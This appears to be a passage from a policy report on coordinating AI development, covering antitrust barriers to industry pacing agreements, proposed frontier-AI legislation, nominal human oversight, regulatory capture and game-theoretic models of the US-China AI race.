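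The companies might reduce the risk further if each promised the auditor only that it would pause a model when that model itself fails. B's release would then depend on B's own test. If the two models are similar and the test is reliable, B's model should fail too, so the scheme would be somewhat slower but perhaps not much less protective. A lawyer would still need to approve it, because the companies would be sharing a standard for when to release products.

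### From Amodei's essay to the lawsuit

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

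*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei's rivals responded to his proposal within hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote at about 11 a.m. that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the industry needed to pace frontier development. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said he would regard the proposal as a bid for favourable regulation if they did not.

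Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent all paid subscribers in the United States. They say the coordination took place largely on 12 September but began with a statement that senior employees of several developers signed in July. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

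There seems to be little public evidence of an agreement. The four executives endorsed a direction, but in the statements reported that day they named no speed limit, starting date or penalty. These omissions should help the companies in court, but they also left each company with little reason to believe that the others would slow down.

Reports on the case so far describe procedural disputes. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, and that the plaintiffs opposed this in October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate. That ruling keeps SpaceXAI in the case with the others but doesn't decide whether the companies broke the law.

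Meanwhile, four nonprofit organisations sought the opposite result in November, when they asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Three of the developers' most prominent products are thus the subject of both this lawsuit and the one over slowing down.

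### What regulators said

Amodei had asked the government to mediate discussions between developers, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need an exemption to begin. But by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

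An analysis on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles, collects the replies of current and former antitrust officials. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law left room for safety work and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate safety collaboration needed no exemption because the law didn't prohibit it. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

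Some competitors objected too, including Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere. He said that a few commercially aligned companies in one country should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. His objection is strongest against an agreement that limits newcomers as well as its own members, because a company with an older model could then lose its chance to catch up.

The officials and the developers were partly talking about different activities. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. By the same reasoning, AI developers could probably tell one another about a newly discovered vulnerability or a dangerous incident. The 2014 statement doesn't cover agreements about how fast to improve models or when to release them. Evan Miller, an antitrust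 lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. An existing law on joint research offers companies only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

New guidance could reassure developers without settling the matter. In March, Felstead proposed in Lawfare that the agencies announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that by July the two agencies were revising their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Bloomberg reported in September that the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors were still debating on 17 November whether existing law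 was enough or the agencies needed to be clearer.

Federal agencies issue guidance to explain when they intend to sue companies. A judge may find it persuasive, but it can't stop subscribers or a state from suing, and only Congress can create a new exemption. An adviser can therefore recommend that companies share incident reports now, under a lawyer's supervision. If the adviser recommends that they agree on a slower pace, the first step should be to request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Even with a favourable letter, the companies would still risk private lawsuits.

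### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and says Trump called the accord morally binding although nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

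The accord could make the companies' conduct easier to observe, if the auditors are independent and publish what they find. As reported, it doesn't limit how fast the companies may develop or release models, so it probably doesn't violate the rule against output limits, but it also doesn't reduce the pressure to move quickly. A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That risk may matter to companies that depend on the federal government, but its effect is hard to estimate in advance.

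### Could AI representatives make the deal?

Some AI researchers hope that AI will make agreements easier to reach. If every person and company had a loyal AI representative, the representatives might notice a collective action trap and negotiate a way out. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, even if each representative served its owner perfectly, though at least one of them is unsure. Others reply that a truly loyal AI would extend its owner's abilities and so help its owner resist a gradual loss of influence.

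The optimists have a good case where bargaining fails because it takes too much effort. Hume's thousand neighbours could not drain their meadow partly because nobody can negotiate with 999 other people and then check that they all did their share. A thousand AI representatives might exchange offers in minutes, draft a conditional contract and monitor the work.

But easier bargaining doesn't change the payoffs. A loyal representative for one of the four companies in the coalition above would calculate that its owner would get 0.0313 by leaving and 0.0275 by staying, and would advise leaving. To do better, representatives would need a way to bind their owners that the owners lack today. Suppose all seven representatives could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, and could prove that they would never accept one with fewer signatories. Each would sign, because refusing would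 leave its owner with 0.016 instead of 0.061.

The same ability could also wreck the agreement, because a representative might irrevocably commit its owner to staying out before the others had committed to anything. If the remaining six could still bind themselves to cooperate, they would earn 0.0475 each and the company outside would earn 0.0913. Every company would want to be the one outside, and if several made the same commitment at once, few would be left in the coalition. Sceptics worry that AI diplomats in an arms race might similarly compete to commit first. A state with a less capable diplomat might also refuse a complicated treaty for fear of losing power under terms it didn't fully understand.

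Representatives also need something to bargain with. If companies no longer need people's labour, even a skilled and loyal negotiator may get little for the people it represents. The disagreement is partly about whether collective action problems become easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent. Researchers could begin to test this by having AI agents of different abilities negotiate the seven-company problem, with and without the power to make binding commitments.

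## Rules and standards that bind every competitor

Rivals who would each break a voluntary agreement may still want a rule that binds them all. The economist Thomas Schelling described this preference in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). In 1969 an opponent's stick had fractured the skull of Ted Green of the Boston Bruins, yet many professionals still refused to wear helmets. Some thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't because the other players didn't. He said nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one.

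The player was being consistent. When he dresses for a game, he decides only whether to wear a helmet himself, and his opponents will be bareheaded either way. A rule would change what everyone wears, so he judges it by comparing a league in which everyone wears a helmet with one in which nobody does.

In 1979 the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players but let existing players sign a waiver. The last player without a helmet retired in 1997. The waiver did little to weaken the rule in the long run, because the number of exempt players could only shrink. A similar exemption for companies that already use AI would be riskier, since they could automate much more while exempt.

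### How a mandate changes the choice

Alarm companies A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both should support a law that requires them to keep their human agents. But once the law passes, each would still earn more by secretly automating.

Suppose inspectors catch a quarter of the companies that break the law, and a company they catch pays a fine but keeps its extra profit. If B obeys, A gains $2 million by automating, so the fine must exceed $8 million to deter it. If B disobeys, A gains $4 million by automating too, so the fine must exceed $16 million. A fine of $12 million turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each company obeys if it expects the other to. Early, visible inspections could then determine whether the law works, because they affect what each company expects its rival to do.

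Schelling also asked how many people have to hold back before they benefit, even if everyone else doesn't. In the seven-company layoff model, suppose a law limits some companies to automating 35% of their tasks while the rest automate 65%. If the law covers four companies, each of the four earns 0.016 per task-position (computed here from the same profit equation), which is no more than it would earn without the law. If it covers five, each of the five earns 0.031.

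A voluntary group of five would break up, but companies can't opt out of a law. They can, however, lobby for exemptions. If one of the five won an exemption, its profit would rise from 0.031 to 0.076, and profit for the four still bound by the law would fall back to 0.016.

### What the rule has to specify

A rule like "Keep a human involved in emergency calls" would be too vague to have any of these effects. It leaves unclear whether a human must answer the call, judge whether the alarm is false, or decide whether to send the police. "Involved" could mean that a person speaks to the caller, or only that a person can listen to a recording the next day. The rule also has to name an inspector and a penalty, and specify whom it covers. If it covers only companies based in one state, customers may move to cheaper services elsewhere. This shift of a restricted activity to actors the restriction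 does not cover is called leakage.

California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone concerns a narrower choice. California laws passed that year ordinarily apply from 1 January 2027. Legislators had tried before with Senate Bill 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he considered its notice requirements too broad. The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach from the vetoed bill.

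| | California's Senate Bill 7 (vetoed) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision covered** | Disciplining or dismissing a worker, or deactivating the worker's account | Listed high-risk uses, including hiring, promotion, dismissal and credit scoring |
| **Human involvement** | If the employer relies mainly on software, a person reviews its output and other relevant information | A trained person with the authority to intervene oversees the system |
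| **Who checks** | The state Labor Commissioner or public prosecutors | National regulators |
| **Penalty** | $500 per violation | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (smaller companies face the lower figure) |
| **Outside the duty** | Decisions in which software plays a minor part need no special review | Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people |

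A penalty of $500 would often be too small to make an employer pay for real review. If a proper review costs $100 and inspectors find one violation in ten, an employer saves $100 each time it skips a review and pays an average of $50 in fines. Inspectors would have to find more than one violation in five before obeying became cheaper. Lawsuits for wrongful dismissal add to the employer's risk, but only where the worker has some other legal claim.

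The EU act divides the duty between the company that makes an AI system and the organisation that uses it. The maker must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The organisation must assign someone with the competence and authority to do these things. The act also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output, which reduces leakage. After a postponement, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and dismissal, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval.

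### When the reviewer approves everything

Suppose software selects workers for dismissal and a manager clicks "approve" on every name. The employer has complied with a rule that requires only human involvement, because a person took part in each decision. This is nominal compliance, which meets a rule's wording but not its purpose. It also recreates the trap, because an employer that pays for careful review has to compete with employers that don't.

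In health insurance, for example, ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help deny more than 300,000 claims in two months. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a medical file. Cigna disputed the account and said the process helped it pay doctors faster.

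More conscientious reviewers may struggle too. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people often can't provide the oversight they require. Reviewers defer to the software's mistakes or override its correct outputs. Requiring human oversight can therefore make a poor system look safe and shift the blame to the person overseeing it.

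Better AI doesn't necessarily solve this. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that paying people to check AI properly becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. A reviewer who rarely finds a mistake is tempted to stop looking, and the employer rarely gets a chance to notice.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why. Checking a case carefully takes the reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches any mistake. The employer can't see the effort, so it pays a fee for each case in which no mistake later comes to light. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a reviewer who doesn't check loses the fee 10% of the time, so a fee of $10 is just enough to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the fee has to be $100.

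The benefit of checking falls at the same time. If each missed mistake costs the employer $5,000, careful review saves an average of $500 per case when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but only $50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. The employer won't pay $100 to save $50, so it gives up on real oversight, even though a check that takes $1 of effort would still be worth making.

An employer could instead pay reviewers for each mistake they find. With a 1% error rate, a $100 bounty costs only $1 per case on average. But reviewers would have a reason to report mistakes that aren't there, so somebody would have to check their reports.

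Planted errors are another solution. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. If the employer planted nine false cases in every hundred, a reviewer who didn't look would be caught about as often as with the less reliable AI, and a fee of about $10 would again be enough. A regulator could require such tests and publish the results. Test results are more informative than approval rates, because a reviewer who approves everything may be lazy or working with software that is nearly always right.

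Courts can also refuse to treat token involvement as human judgement. Since 2018, EU data protection law has restricted significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even if the lender's employee makes the final choice.

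### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Lawmakers can start by requiring what companies already do, such as publishing safety frameworks. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish them and report critical incidents. Tam's *United States* describes how other states are following, with a New York law that applies from January 2027 and annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028. California also requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but each developer writes its own, so a company under competitive pressure can promise less.

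The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further for the biggest companies. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* explains that large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Very large developers would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework, if followed, is adequate, which would make it harder to pass with a framework that promises little.

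Regulators can give weight to a standard without making it compulsory. The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers is formally voluntary, but the European Commission has indicated that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Commission has also told signatories that they can count on "increased trust". A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the AI Act and persuade the Commission by other means that it does.

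Large buyers have similar power. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate to win certain contracts that involve sensitive information. A city that buys alarm monitoring could likewise insist that a person answer every call. Every bidder would then include the cost of human agents in its price, so none would lose the contract by employing them. The rule wouldn't apply to companies that don't want the city's business.

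A labour contract can cover most of an industry. In 2023, after a 148-day strike, the Writers Guild of America reached an agreement with the alliance that bargains for Hollywood's main studios. The agreement provides that AI can't write or rewrite scripts for the purposes of the contract, and that AI-generated text doesn't count as source material. Writers may use AI if the studio consents, but a studio can't require them to, and it has to tell them if any material it gives them was generated by AI.

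Studios can still generate a script with AI under these terms, but they save less by doing so. Without the terms, a studio could generate a rough draft and pay a writer the lower fee for rewriting someone else's work. Under the contract, the AI draft doesn't lower the writer's pay or credit. Every studio that signed faces the same restriction, so none gains an advantage over another by using AI for the first draft.

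This route also avoids some of the antitrust problems described in the previous section. American law exempts much collective bargaining over pay and working conditions from antitrust claims, even when several employers negotiate together. Alarm companies that can't safely agree among themselves to keep their agents might lawfully reach a similar result through a contract with the agents' union, if the union is really bargaining for its members and a lawyer has checked the terms.

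Limiting AI through union contracts depends on workers who can stop production, and many call-centre agents have no union. The limits also last only as long as the contract. The writers' 2023 contract ran until 1 May 2026, so its AI terms were open to bargaining again after less than three years. If AI can replace a union's members more easily by the time their contract expires, the union's threat to strike is weaker. Producers outside the writers' agreement could use AI as they liked while it was in force.

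### Amodei's five principles for legislation

Frontier developers have no union contract of this kind, so proposals to bind them rely on law. In his September 2026 essay, quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei argued that regulation is the most effective way to slow frontier development because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". His November essay listed five principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News' Japanese report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the principles would apply to companies whose AI is at or near the frontier.

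| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release, and public disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or licensed organisation, with government power to block models that pose unacceptable risks |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators with access like an employee's |
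| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help to improve later ones |
| Pacing the frontier | Government power to block models whose safeguards don't match their abilities |

The first three principles would mainly reveal danger and let the government stop a particular model, while the last two would slow the whole field. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article with a detailed summary of the plan, notes that the power to slow the field wouldn't depend on an imminent risk. A federal agency would set safety requirements for each level of ability, and a company that fell short would have to stop until it met them. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

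Currently, a developer that takes two months to improve its safeguards risks being overtaken by one that doesn't. The proposed law would make both meet its requirements before continuing, and the more careful developer might meet them first. Anthropic's own revised policy left out this situation, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards.

The speed limit's wait of 60 to 90 days is far stricter than the 14 days that Anthropic adopted for itself. If a company advanced the frontier every four months, this wait would keep its newest model out of capability research for between half and three-quarters of the time. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI considers even this wait too short, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and says that nothing in the essay would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. The responsible agency could extend the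 wait. The law would probably also exempt safety and security research, so the agency would need enough access to see whether a company was using the exemption to improve a model's abilities.

Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He would also keep existing liability law alongside the new rules. By late November, none of the federal proposals for mandatory audits, testing or shutdown powers had become law.

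Small drafting choices can make such a law much weaker. OpenAI has proposed compulsory testing before a model's release by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the centre could not block the release and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Understaffing alone would then make compliance nominal, because developers could release models before testing was finished.

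A stronger power to block models also brings the risk that a government will use it to punish a developer or help its rivals. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Trump administration banned exports of two Anthropic models on national security grounds, shortly after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wanted to limit the power to four kinds of risk and add protections against political favouritism.

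Anthropic's lobbying didn't match the November essay. In the autumn it circulated a draft bill to congressional offices. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz judged the draft similar to the FRONTIER Act but with weaker enforcement and broader limits on state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out ideas from the September essay because the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. Mowshowitz quotes and rejects this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI proposed testing the company's intentions by writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

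### Do fixed costs protect large companies?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to serve itself, and blamed it for state regulation that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In August 2026 he warned that an AI agency would leave models in long queues for approval and become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences.

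The economic argument is that a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes audits as fixed costs that a large company can easily absorb and a startup cannot. A compliance cost of $20 million a year, for example, would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at the $65 billion annual rate reported in August, but 20% of revenue for a startup with $100 million in annual sales. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2018 that Facebook had the resources to follow additional rules and that a smaller company might find it harder.

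Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) reports Amodei's argument that many rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training spending, or apply only to the most capable models. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties likewise apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

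Hot Air objects that sample legislation from Anthropic defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ computing operations. Today's leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, and California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶. A low computing threshold could cover companies far behind the frontier, but the bill might still spare startups if it also exempted companies with low revenue.

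Kahn accepts that large companies may find compliance easier, but thinks the rules can still leave the public better off. San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them, which shows that regulation and competition can coexist. The example is less reassuring for frontier AI, where the cost of computing power already keeps most companies out and another barrier could matter more.

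Sacks may be right about Anthropic's interests even if he is wrong that the rules would do harm. A company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, just as a player who already wears a helmet would benefit from a rule that makes his opponents wear one. An adviser needs to know whether a rule that costs newcomers less would protect the public equally well.

Exempting small companies is the obvious way to do that, but a company's size isn't a reliable guide to how dangerous its models are, as DeepSeek's success with limited computing power showed. If the strictest rules depend on revenue, they don't cover a small company with a very capable model. Basing them on the model's capability would cover that company, but it would then face the full cost of compliance just as it catches up with its larger rivals.

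The government could keep the ability test and pay for it, which would remove much of the fixed cost. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Amuse on X worries about a shortage of assessors and imagines a system where only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office check the assessor market every year for barriers to entry. A law could also guarantee newcomers a testing date, so established developers can't fill the queue.

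Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, fear another kind of capture. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so companies could continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". A cheaper test wouldn't answer that objection. If the regulator can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, its approval means little to the public, and a developer that spends more on safety gets the same certificate as one that doesn't.

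## When governments are the competitors

A national law can end the race among a country's own companies without ending the race between countries. Suppose Congress passed the speed limit that Amodei proposes. No American company would lose ground to another, but Chinese developers could go on using their newest models to build better ones. A government that fears losing its lead over them may reject the law for the same reason that a company refuses to pause alone. Advice to regulate then runs into the same trap among governments, and no higher authority can bind them all.

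Whether a law gives foreign rivals an advantage depends on what it restricts. If a country requires human agents on alarm calls, it can apply the rule to every company that sells monitoring there, wherever its call centre is, so foreign rivals gain little. But slowing its own frontier developers doesn't stop another country's army from using better models. States can also survive losses that would close a company. A government that says it can't hold back is usually making a claim about war, and an adviser should examine that claim separately from the economic one.

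### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

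A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when

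*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 and five teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. Every team would prefer that all five choose complete safety, because its expected payoff would rise from 0.08 to 0.2. But a team that trusted the other four to take full precautions would gain by reducing its own.

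The table gives the chance of disaster for *μ* = 2, computed here from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **5 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **2 teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

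More teams make the race more dangerous in every column. Each team is less likely to win, so its own recklessness is less likely to cause the disaster and it has less reason to be careful. But adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is about 5% with two teams and 4% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

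Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk. A team that knows it is weak can catch up only by cutting safety. When every team knows all the capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how cautious it can be. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. Better intelligence about a rival can therefore make a race more dangerous, although secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

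Merging a country's developers into one national project would reduce the number of teams, but a contest between two governments may be more hostile than one among companies. If five teams with an enmity of 0.5 became two with an enmity of 1, and everyone knew everyone's capability, the modelled risk would fall only from 45% to 42%. These percentages depend on invented inputs, and the model assumes a single race that one team wins outright. It can be used to work out whether each change raises or lowers the risk, but not to estimate how dangerous the present contest is.

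### Which game are the United States and China playing?

American officials who want to race often describe a prisoner's dilemma in which racing can give the United States a decisive lead if China holds back and is necessary to avoid defeat if China races. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the same assumptions, that superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival, but argue that these imply a race raises the risks of great-power war, losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game, and that cooperation is achievable.

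A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage next year has a motive to attack this year. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

An example with invented numbers shows where the two readings differ. Suppose each state values mutual restraint at 10, winning a race at 20, losing one at 2 and a catastrophe at 0. Let *q* be the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, whether one state races or both do. A state that races alone gets 20(1 − *q*) on average. If both race and are equally likely to win, each gets 11(1 − *q*), while a state that holds back alone gets 2(1 − *q*).

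| Chance of catastrophe | What the two states face |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | No trap, since both prefer a race to mutual restraint |
| 9% to 50% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 50% | Assurance game |

At *q* = 60%, a state should hold back if it is at least 64% confident that the other will. At *q* = 30%, no amount of confidence is enough, even though both states would be better off if both held back.

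Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore holds only if even racing alone is so dangerous that a state would give up a certain victory to avoid it. But a state whose rival has stopped can take its time, which should make its project safer. If racing alone carries a 20% risk and racing together 60%, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma again, because racing alone is worth 16. The risk of preventive war partly answers this objection, since a rival might attack a state that raced alone, however carefully that state worked.

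Others doubt that there is a decisive prize to win. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling if governments act on it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the idea in an essay opposing safety regulation. A company that wants to avoid domestic rules benefits from the idea whether or not it is true, so an adviser shouldn't count the company's warnings about a race as independent evidence.

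An article in Lawfare objects that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals rapidly copy one another's knowledge. That would shrink the prize in the example above. If winning were worth 12 instead of 20, racing alone would beat mutual restraint only when the risk was below 17%. Quick copying would also mean that a state lost less by holding back for a while, since it could catch up later.

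A government's public statements can't show whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because a state in either has reason to claim that it would stop if its rival did. Its actions once it believes its rival has stopped would be more informative. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb, yet the Manhattan Project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the project for fear of a German bomb, left. The decision to continue looks more like a prisoner's dilemma than an assurance game, although the United States was still at war with Japan and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

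A similar test for AI could begin with one government pausing a single verifiable activity for a month to see whether the other followed or sped up. Internal documents would also help if they recorded how likely officials thought a catastrophe was and how much they planned to spend if the other side slowed down. Plans to keep spending the same amount would suggest that they preferred to race whatever the rival did.

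### What governments did in 2026

President Trump's statements raise the possibility that the United States isn't in a trap. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told other leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). A government that rejects a rule binding everyone does not seem to want mutual restraint. But Trump also said that he and President Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they didn't destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). He may favour joint limits on a few dangers and a race in everything else.

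Chinese officials talk more about cooperation. In July Xi said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he urged countries to use open-source AI. In September a foreign ministry spokesman said that China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (Yeni Safak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). None of these statements commits China to developing AI more slowly, and releasing open-source models would make a later limit harder to enforce because anyone could copy them.

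Chinese and US negotiators met between 20 and 23 September and held a first session on AI under Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. After Xi's state visit that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

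In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). His plan included no commitment to slow development. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the next round as due, and noted that public statements left out who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert.

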